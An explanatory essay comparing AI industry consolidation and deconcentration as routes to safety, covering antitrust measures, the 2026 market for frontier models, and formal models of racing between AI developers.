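# Consolidation or deconcentration: which market structure makes AI safer?

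## What would consolidation and deconcentration each change in the AI industry?

The market structure of artificial intelligence describes who builds the most capable AI systems, who owns those builders, and who supplies the chips and data centres that the systems run on. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about which structure is safest. Some AI safety researchers fear that competition to build the most powerful system gives each company a reason to cut testing short. They think an industry with fewer companies might take more care. Antimonopoly scholars, and groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, fear the companies' power. If a few firms control a technology that everyone else needs, they can overcharge or shut out anyone they choose, and their mistakes affect everyone who depends on them.

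A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models that are the most capable of their time or close to it. Racing means developing AI faster and less carefully than a company would choose to if its rivals also slowed down. A company that would move just as fast without rivals is not racing in this sense, even if it is reckless. Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent frontier developers, whether because two merge, one gives up, or high costs keep newcomers out. Deconcentration is policy that divides, separates or constrains dominant firms to spread control over AI more widely. Consolidation concerns how many companies build frontier models, while much of deconcentration concerns what else those companies own and how they treat their customers, so the two are not exact opposites.

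### Four layers, from chips to applications

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI supply chain, or AI stack, into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. At the time, asking ChatGPT a question used all four. The ChatGPT application passed the question to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

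The chip layer is the most concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman collected estimates, mostly from 2023, that put Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors between 80 and 95 per cent. TSMC had 58.5 per cent of contract chip manufacturing in 2022, against 15.8 per cent for Samsung, the only other company able to make comparably small and powerful chips. Both need printing machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, for up to $200 million each. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have designed their own AI chips, which gives Nvidia some competition but also ties the chip layer more closely to the companies above it.

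Cloud companies own data centres and rent out computing power. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud dominate the business. Estimates from around 2021 give Amazon more than 30 per cent of the market, and in some cases nearly 40, with Microsoft at about 20 per cent and Google further behind. Few companies can afford to build data centres, and customers find it hard to switch providers because they have to rewrite software, retrain staff and sometimes pay a fee to take their data out. Entering the business has also become more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

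In the model layer, developers gather and clean data, train a model on it, and decide who may use the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known leading developers. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download and run. Hugging Face is the best-known site for downloading them. Applications are the products people use, such as chatbots, coding tools and medical software. New ones appear constantly, and most depend on a model that somebody else trained.

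### Mergers, breakups and the rules in between

Horizontal integration combines competitors at the same layer. If OpenAI bought Anthropic, there would be one fewer frontier developer. Vertical integration puts different layers under one company. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and sells applications that use them.

A breakup order divides an existing company into independent companies. A court might order Alphabet, Google's parent, to turn Google DeepMind into a separate business. Structural separation is a general rule that bars any firm in one layer of the stack from owning or operating a business in another. If such a rule kept cloud providers out of the model layer, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would each have to choose between selling cloud services and developing models. Public-utility rules don't change who owns a provider that others depend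 on. They require it to treat customers equally, offer open access and make its systems work with competitors' systems (interoperability), and they sometimes regulate its prices. Under such rules, Amazon might have to rent its AI chips to every model developer at the same published price, including developers whose models compete with its own.

In a pacing agreement, competing developers agree to limit how fast they advance capabilities. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could promise not to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power before a certain date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to coordinate on its pace. A speed limit that binds every developer, whether through an agreement or a law, is a common rule.

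These measures affect the number of frontier developers differently. A horizontal merger reduces it by one. A pacing agreement keeps the number the same and tries to change how developers behave. Splitting DeepMind from Google would also leave the number unchanged, because DeepMind would replace Google as a frontier developer. Only a breakup that split one lab into two viable labs would directly add a developer, and none of the examples above does that. Separation could even reduce the number if a lab fell behind after losing a rich parent company.

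The two aims conflict most plainly over access rules. Narechania and Sitaraman want equal access to data partly so that more companies can build and train new models. An antimonopoly scholar will count each successful newcomer as a gain, but a researcher who fears the race will see a newcomer that reaches the frontier as another competitor with a reason to hurry.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They take each company's share of the market in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

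HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Five equal firms have 20 per cent each and score 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the new company has 40 per cent and the index rises to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. A merger of firms with shares a and b always adds 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount, and here 2ab is 2 × 20 × 20 = 800. If a court instead split one of the five original firms in half, the index would fall by only 200, to 1,800.

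*Guideline 1* of the Merger Guidelines, which the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, classes a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated and an increase of more than 100 points as significant. The two agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it produces both, or if it gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market and raises the index by more than 100 points. Our five equal firms are already above 1,800 points, and a merger of two would add eight times the 100-point threshold. Even with six equal firms, which score 1,667, a merger of two would bring the index to about 2,222.

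The companies can try to rebut the presumption. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, notes that the guidelines state enforcement policy and do not bind the courts. They were still in use in the autumn of 2026. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter, cites them on the failing-firm defence, under which a company close to collapse may sell itself to a buyer that the agencies would otherwise oppose. The company has to show a grave probability of failure, not just falling sales or net losses, and little or no hope of restructuring in bankruptcy. In a hospital case that year, the FTC also pressed the seller to look for a buyer other than its local competitor. A frontier developer that had spent all its investors' money therefore could not count on a quick sale to a rival.

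The index does not measure how many developers are racing. Suppose five frontier developers have 60, 30, 5, 3 and 2 per cent of sales. The index is 4,538, more than double the figure for five equal firms, although the number of developers is the same and the smallest seller may have the best model. If the two smallest merged, the index would rise by only 12 points, far below anything the agencies treat as significant, but the race would lose one developer, just as it would if the two largest merged. The index also leaves out a company that has trained a leading model but not yet sold it, because its share of sales is zero.

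The agencies may count significant competitors instead of squaring market shares. The Department of Justice finds this most useful when shares are hard to measure or when there is a wide gap between the main competitors and the rest. The and result is closer to what a safety researcher would want to know, but it is still only a count of sellers. The HHI also does not reflect minority stakes that one company holds in another, and in AI these stakes are large.

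### The industry in 2026

The model layer is crowded when measured by capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows the best score for each of nine developers in the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of 2 July 2026.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Released | Score |
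|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 |
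| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 |

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores in July was well within the margin of error, with uncertainty ranges of 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167 in September.

AI models usually hold the lead only briefly. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after its release, and no model since has come close to that. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on Epoch's findings, counts 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Because this count tracks models, it overstates how often one company overtakes another. When GPT-5.5 Pro passed GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, for example, OpenAI replaced its own model at the top. Quick releases from a single developer would produce the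 same figures as a close race among several.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That gap is about 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in cyber capabilities is longer, at six to seven months, according to the October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. A merger of two American labs would not set back any of these developers. It could gain time only to the extent that the merged company slowed down, and the other developers might use that time to catch up.

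Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply it more cheaply than several could, because training a model costs a great deal and each further use costs little. They thought the market might settle at one producer or a handful. A year later there was little sign of that. *Neural Network Effects*, an October 2024 article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) on follow-up work by the same two economists, found 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92 per cent, and some observers thought that the leading labs barely covered their running costs. The market may still concentrate as training costs grow. For now the labs compete fiercely, and they buy or rent their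 computing power from a much smaller group of suppliers, who earn money whichever lab is ahead.

Several of those suppliers also own stakes in the competing labs. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27 per cent, with rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet booked about $28.7 billion in unrealised gains on AI in the same quarter, but the article gives no separate figure for Anthropic, in which Alphabet also invests. Alphabet therefore owns one frontier developer outright, has a stake in another, and competes with both Microsoft and Amazon in cloud computing. AI Central argues that such stakes align the companies' incentives without any explicit agreement. That is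 plausible, but the pace of releases and the price cuts suggest that the labs still compete hard.

The two big acquisitions of 2026 were also vertical. Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia already had a minority investment in Hugging Face, as did Google, Amazon and the chip makers AMD and Intel. It will now own the platform where developers who use its competitors' chips also publish their models. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, bought the coding application Cursor. OpenAI announced in August that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the date.

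Neither purchase removes a frontier developer, so neither counts as consolidation, and an HHI for the model layer would not change. An antimonopoly scholar would still worry about such deals, because Cursor's customers may lose access to a supplier's models as a result of who bought the company, even though no labs merged.

Other deals involve no purchase. The National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*, from November 2026, describes AI companies trying out licensing agreements, strategic alliances and "acqui-hires", in which a company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. Merger counts therefore leave out some of the ways independent developers disappear.

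### Two meanings of risk

Safety researchers who favour fewer developers worry mostly about two risks. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and people cannot stop it. The second is mass-casualty misuse, in which someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, for example. One careless developer at the frontier could be enough to cause either, so these researchers care more about the number of developers and the pressure on each than about market shares.

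Antimonopoly scholars start from other harms. The first is dependence. A business that has built its product on one company's model or cloud cannot easily leave when the price rises or the quality falls. The second is abuse of power. A cloud company with its own models can favour them over its customers' models, or copy a customer's product. Narechania and Sitaraman add that great wealth and control over information bring political influence. The third is systemic failure. If a single company or location makes an essential component, a breakdown there can spread through the economy. Vipra and Korinek describe the equivalent for models, where one flaw turns up everywhere because everyone uses the same one or two systems. They also list regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to control. All of these harms depend on whether customers and governments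 have alternatives.

Vipra and Korinek are unusual in taking both sets of harms seriously in one paper. They write that competitive pressure might lead producers to release AI products sooner and spend less on safety research, so producers in a concentrated market could be more willing to consider the risks of accidents and misuse. But concentration also weakens the market pressure to keep prices low and quality, including safety, high. They conclude that regulators would have to supply that pressure, much as they do for public utilities.

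The two meanings conflict most clearly over open-weight models. Vipra and Korinek count these models as a check on concentration but also as a growing safety risk, because malicious actors can download them too. A strong open-weight release gives businesses an alternative to OpenAI or Google, but no company can cut off users who misuse it.

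## Why do some safety researchers prefer fewer frontier developers?

Suppose a frontier developer has just trained a model and would like to test it for three months before release. If its closest competitor is a year behind, the delay costs it three months of sales. If a competitor will release an equally good model in six weeks, the developer would also lose its lead by waiting. Researchers who favour fewer developers think that more companies would take the three months if nobody was close behind them.

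Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) worked through this reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three were at OpenAI. They assume that being first is valuable because the first company to build a new kind of system can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else. They also assume that care takes time and money, because a responsible developer has to test its systems, study their effects on society, and sometimes delay or abandon a product. A company with competitors gains more from speed, so it will spend less on care than it would if it were sure of coming first.

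The cuts can then spread, because a company that tests less and moves faster improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to test less too. They may end up in the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful. A price war works the same way, except that it benefits customers, while the public bears much of the harm from an unsafe AI system.

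On this reasoning, how close the competitors are matters more than their number. If the second-place company drops out, the leader gains time until the third catches up, but it gains almost nothing if the ninth drops out. On Epoch AI's July 2026 scores, the exit of either OpenAI or Anthropic would have left the other about six points ahead of Google DeepMind. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about eight points, or four months, so the remaining leader might have gained a few months at most. Google's score also came from a model released in February, so its real position was probably stronger.

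Both assumptions are open to doubt, and Askell and colleagues present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make selling unsafe drugs expensive. They add that a company that could keep out all competitors would probably have less commercial reason to make its product safe, though it would still have some.

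*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adds that even an imagined race can be harmful, because companies may speed up if they believe they are in one. They are less likely to believe this when they have fewer competitors.

### Each developer is another chance of a mistake

Fewer developers might be safer even if nobody raced. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when each member of a group can take the same action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for the world, but each has to judge whether the action would do good or harm, and some will judge wrongly. Under this "unilateralist's curse", a harmful action happens if even one of them thinks it would do good.

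Suppose each of N developers has a probability p of misjudging a harmful release as a good one, and they make their mistakes independently. The probability that at least one goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In one of the paper's examples, the action has a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to 29 per cent with two people, 40 with three, about 50 with four and 58 with five. If the same figures held for AI developers, a merger that turned five developers into four would reduce the risk by about eight percentage points, and a merger of the last two would reduce it by 13.

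This probably overstates the benefit of a merger, because frontier developers don't make mistakes independently. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use similar tests. If they all judged every release the same way, five developers would be no more likely to make this kind of mistake than one.

The curse concerns honest mistakes, but the same formula shows how much one reckless company can raise the risk. If four careful developers each have a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is about 19 per cent. Adding a fifth with a 50 per cent chance raises the total to 59 per cent. Merging two of the careful developers would then lower it only to 57 per cent, while removing the reckless one would return it to 19 per cent. The effect of consolidation can therefore depend far more on which developer disappears than on how many do.

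Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone who could act alone hold back enough to cancel out the bias, for example by consulting the others or demanding stronger evidence. They don't recommend reducing the number of people who can act. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, while two should each wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and four for at least 1. A developer that knows it has competitors should thus be more cautious than one without any, but racing pushes it to be less cautious.

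An opposing essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that the philosophers concede history does not clearly support their principle. Acting alone can also do good. A single developer could publish a safety method that its competitors would have kept secret, and this is also less likely to happen in an industry with fewer developers.

### Merging, leading, excluding and cooperating

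People who accept some of this reasoning still disagree about what to do. They may favor having developers merge or help the leader, keeping one careful developer well ahead, discouraging newcomers, or getting several developers to cooperate. Only some of these proposals would reduce the number of companies.

In its Charter, first published in April 2018 according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI promised to leave the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) under certain conditions. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The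 race would then have one fewer competitor, without requiring a merger. OpenAI would decide for itself which projects were safety-conscious enough and how close they were, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

The promise has since become less prominent, but OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn it. When OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the new company would publish the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the restructuring, lists the stop-and-assist commitment as surviving along with the rest of the Charter.

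Then, in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which leaves the promise out. Altman writes that people should hold power over AI in a decentralised way, and that a handful of companies should not control superintelligence. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. This cooperation would be temporary, and the companies would remain competitors. A Euronews report, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026), concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the promise intact. But Desmarais also reports that Altman wrote on his blog in April that AGI has a "ring of power" and that nobody should have the ring, which makes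 it hard to imagine him handing the lead to a single competitor.

Other people want one careful developer to stay far enough ahead that it can slow down. AI Impacts describes this hope and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's speculation that DeepMind once planned to gather all the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could take their time checking the work. Holden Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?*, published on Cold Takes, separates a "caution" frame, in which the danger is that anyone builds powerful AI in a rush, from a "competition" frame, in which it matters who builds it. People who want a careful leader to win care about both, so their proposal differs from a general slowdown.

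But a careful developer has to race to get ahead and then choose to use its lead to slow down. In 2026 no developer had much of a lead. A dominant developer would also hold a great deal of power. The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects would ease much of the worry about concentrated power, unless they colluded.

Fewer people openly defend the wish to discourage newcomers. In online debates, safety researchers mostly express it as regret that OpenAI or Anthropic was founded. Rules with another purpose could also discourage newcomers. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that a central body might have to approve the training of significantly more capable models. This requirement would be meant to stop existing developers from cutting corners, but a newcomer would need the same approval before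 it could catch up.

Askell and colleagues want several developers to cooperate on safety while they go on competing in research and products. In their terms, a company cooperates if it keeps its spending on responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects if it lets it fall. They compare what a company can expect from each choice. Let p be its confidence that the other company will cooperate. It should cooperate if:

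p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose the company's payoff is a = 3 if both companies cooperate, b = 0 if it cooperates alone, c = 4 if it defects alone, and d = 1 if both defect. If p is the probability that the other company cooperates, the expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 3p + 1 from defecting, so the company will always defect, however much it trusts the other. Now suppose customers leave a careless company when a careful one is available, and this lowers c to 2. The expected payoff from defecting falls to p + 1, so even without a merger, the company should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

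Companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other more, share a larger gain from cooperating, lose less by being the only careful company, and face a worse outcome if everyone is careless. To change these conditions, Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct mistaken beliefs about their competitors, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those that keep to safety standards.

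Even this approach is easier with fewer companies. If each competitor is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, a developer with one competitor can be 90 per cent sure that the arrangement will hold. With four competitors that decide independently, the chance that all of them keep their word falls to about 66 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues likewise note that any one member can spoil a joint effort that needs everyone.

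Nobody seems to have surveyed safety researchers on whether they prefer mergers or cooperation, so there are no reliable numbers for how many want mergers. Mergers have little support in print. AI Impacts writes that companies should either merge or cooperate with their competitors, while Askell and colleagues ask only for cooperation. AI Impacts also quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who wrote in 2022 that the AI safety community had invested heavily in getting the big labs to coordinate. Forethought's researchers examined the more extreme proposal of merging all Western AGI projects or closing all but the leader, which would need heavy involvement by the US government. They tentatively concluded that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Most people in this camp seem to want fewer companies racing, and would accept the same number of companies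 if they slowed down.

### Why fewer competitors need not mean bigger conglomerates

The argument for having fewer model developers does not support letting them buy their suppliers. AI Impacts illustrates this with an imaginary industry of five companies: one makes the chips, one writes the operating systems, one collects training data, one trains base models and one fine-tunes them. No company has a competitor, so there is no race at any layer, and each depends on others that it does not own or control.

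If any of the five thought AI was getting dangerous, it could hold back its own product, and the others could not switch to a competitor. That could slow everyone down, though it probably couldn't stop progress completely, because there is more than one way to improve an AI system. If a single company owned all five businesses, there would still be no race, but safety would depend on the caution of one management. AI Impacts therefore supports horizontal integration and opposes vertical integration when a technology could be catastrophic. It notes that antitrust enforcers usually treat vertical mergers more leniently than horizontal ones.

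The AI industry in 2026 is closer to the opposite of this ideal. It has many model developers, and several are tied to their suppliers. OpenAI is moving further from the ideal, as Altman writes in *Our principles* that it is "vertically integrating" to lower costs and make its technology easier to use.

Safety researchers who accept this argument could therefore support structural separation between model developers and their cloud and chip suppliers. Most antimonopoly scholars would too, although they would strongly object to a monopoly at each layer. The two camps would also have different reasons for wanting separate suppliers. AI Impacts wants a chip company to be able to refuse a customer it considers reckless. Public-utility rules that required the company to serve every customer equally would remove that power unless they made an exception for safety. A supplier with no competitors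 also earns more when its customers build more, so it may rarely want to refuse anyone.

### The careful newcomer

The most careful company does not necessarily survive consolidation. If care slows companies down and those that fall behind drop out, the careful ones are more likely to go. A forced merger could also leave the less careful company in control. Someone who trusts Anthropic's leaders more than OpenAI's would not feel safer if OpenAI took over Anthropic, especially as Google and the Chinese developers would still be racing. In its Charter, OpenAI tried to address this problem by promising to help only a safety-conscious project, but competitors rarely agree on which of them qualifies.

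Anthropic is the obvious test case because it was founded with safety as its stated purpose, yet added a competitor to the race. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started it in 2021. The company has argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that a careful developer at the frontier can push others to match its standards. OpenAI had already made much of the same argument. Its Charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

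But any group that trusts itself more than the existing developers can reason this way. Each new lab can seem justified to its founders, even though together the labs make the race more crowded. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because when several groups consider whether the world needs another frontier lab, the most confident one starts it. Anthropic also became a very close competitor, with its best model level with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index by July 2026. Askell and colleagues expect close competitors at the frontier to do the most damage to cooperation.

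Anthropic's defenders can answer that OpenAI would have had close competitors anyway, and that competition can also improve safety. Forethought suggests that competing developers might examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. Its researchers think these effects, together with regulation, could make a race between several Western projects less dangerous than it first appears. One reader of the LessWrong version of its note, *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, objected that several projects are only as secure against theft as the weakest of them. Another thought the note had missed the main advantage of a single project, that it would probably be much slower.

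A dispute in early 2026 gave some support to both views. Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use. The administration then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Desmarais reports. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, and some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. The dispute was about military use, not testing or speed, but the incentives were similar. Anthropic lost a large customer, and the government found another supplier almost at once. The boycott shows that some customers will reward a company for restraint, though probably not enough to make up for losing a government.

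## Do formal models show that more competitors mean more danger?

The argument so far suggests that competition makes developers more careless, but it doesn't show whether going from five developers to four would matter a great deal or hardly at all. Three formal models deal directly with the number of developers. In each, developers weigh a better chance of winning against a greater chance of disaster, and the modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. In most versions of these models, more competitors mean more danger. The exceptions depend on facts about the industry that nobody has measured well.

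### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent instead of 40.

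A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the strongest is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The runner-up holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is:

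s = Δ / e

With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent, because the runner-up could pass a more careful leader by giving up very little safety.

Extra teams add to the danger by narrowing the expected lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners helps little. The average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so with µ = 1 and e = 1 the average risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. But a newcomer that ranks third or lower has no effect, which supports the earlier point that the exit of the ninth-best developer would gain the leader almost nothing.

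The results differ if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least en. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams carry no risk, three carry a 33 per cent risk and five carry a 60 per cent risk. With friendlier teams (e = 0.4), the risk stays at zero for up to five teams and rises beyond that.

Extra teams can even reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. A strong team expects to win even if it is careful, so only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the formulas still give a higher risk for five teams (72 per cent) than for two (56 per cent). At µ = 5, where skill matters much more, the risk is 1.3 per cent for five teams and 3 per cent for two.

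AI developers in 2026 are probably closer to the case in which everyone knows the others' capabilities, because outsiders test released models within days, although developers know less about one another's unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging teams to merge. They thought splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams also forgot what they knew about each other. Their formula supports reducing enmity (e) just as strongly as merging teams. Halving e doubles the level of safety at a given lead, so a lead of 0.3 would carry a 40 per cent risk instead of 70 without any team leaving the race.

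### The same resources, divided among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom", but also delays the AGI's arrival.

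They hold the industry's total resources fixed, so when there are more firms, each has less. Each firm then spends a larger share of what it has on speed. As an invented example, suppose the industry has 100 units of chips and staff. Two firms might spend 40 per cent on speed and leave 60 units for safety, while five might spend 70 per cent and leave 30. With five firms, the industry would move faster, and its AGI would be more likely to end in doom.

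As the number of firms grows, the risk of doom can rise until even the winner should expect a net loss. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and doom is worth −300 to every firm, whoever causes it. At a 20 per cent risk of doom, building AGI is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. At 40 per cent it is worth −60. A firm that expects a competitor to build AGI with the same 40 per cent risk still prefers to build it first, because coming second is worth −120. Each firm therefore keeps racing, even though all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI.

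Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define the critical market size as the number of firms at which the expected value turns negative. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result by treating the decision to build AGI as an investment that a firm could postpone. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms invest at an expected loss.

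The same arithmetic also allows a pause, at least between two developers. In the example, the expected value of building AGI turns negative once the risk passes 25 per cent. Above that point, a firm that is sure its only competitor will pause would rather pause too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, gives the general threshold as W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Above the threshold, racing and pausing are both stable, and what each developer does depends on what it expects the other to do. With more developers, a pause requires more of them to be sure of one another.

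Giving each firm more chips or money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the critical market size. The risk falls if there are fewer firms than the critical number and rises if there are more. The likely reason is that below the critical number, a firm expects to gain from AGI, and spending on safety protects that gain. A firm that can already move quickly also has less to gain from moving faster, so it can put more of any extra resources into safety. Above the critical number, a firm builds AGI mainly to stop others from getting there first, and puts extra resources into the race.

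Faster development is therefore not always more dangerous in this model. A limit on computing power could raise the risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. She and her colleagues also find that a government project that put safety before speed could make private firms more cautious, even though it would add a competitor.

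### Gan's hurdle for a month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (November 2026), models the AI race quantitatively. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It also uses 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

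Gan models the danger of a catastrophic failure or loss of control as a monthly hazard rate that adds up over time. A total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. Slowing down gives safety research more time to catch up, so up to a point each month of delay lowers the total hazard. Gan calculates how large that reduction must be for a lab to accept the delay, and calls this the lab's hurdle.

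If one of three equal labs delays by a month, it receives its payoff a month later, which reduces the payoff's present value by the monthly discount rate, r, or 0.25 per cent. The delay also puts it a month behind both competitors, which lowers its chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a competitor by e^κ, where κ, the contest sensitivity, is 7.5 per cent a month.

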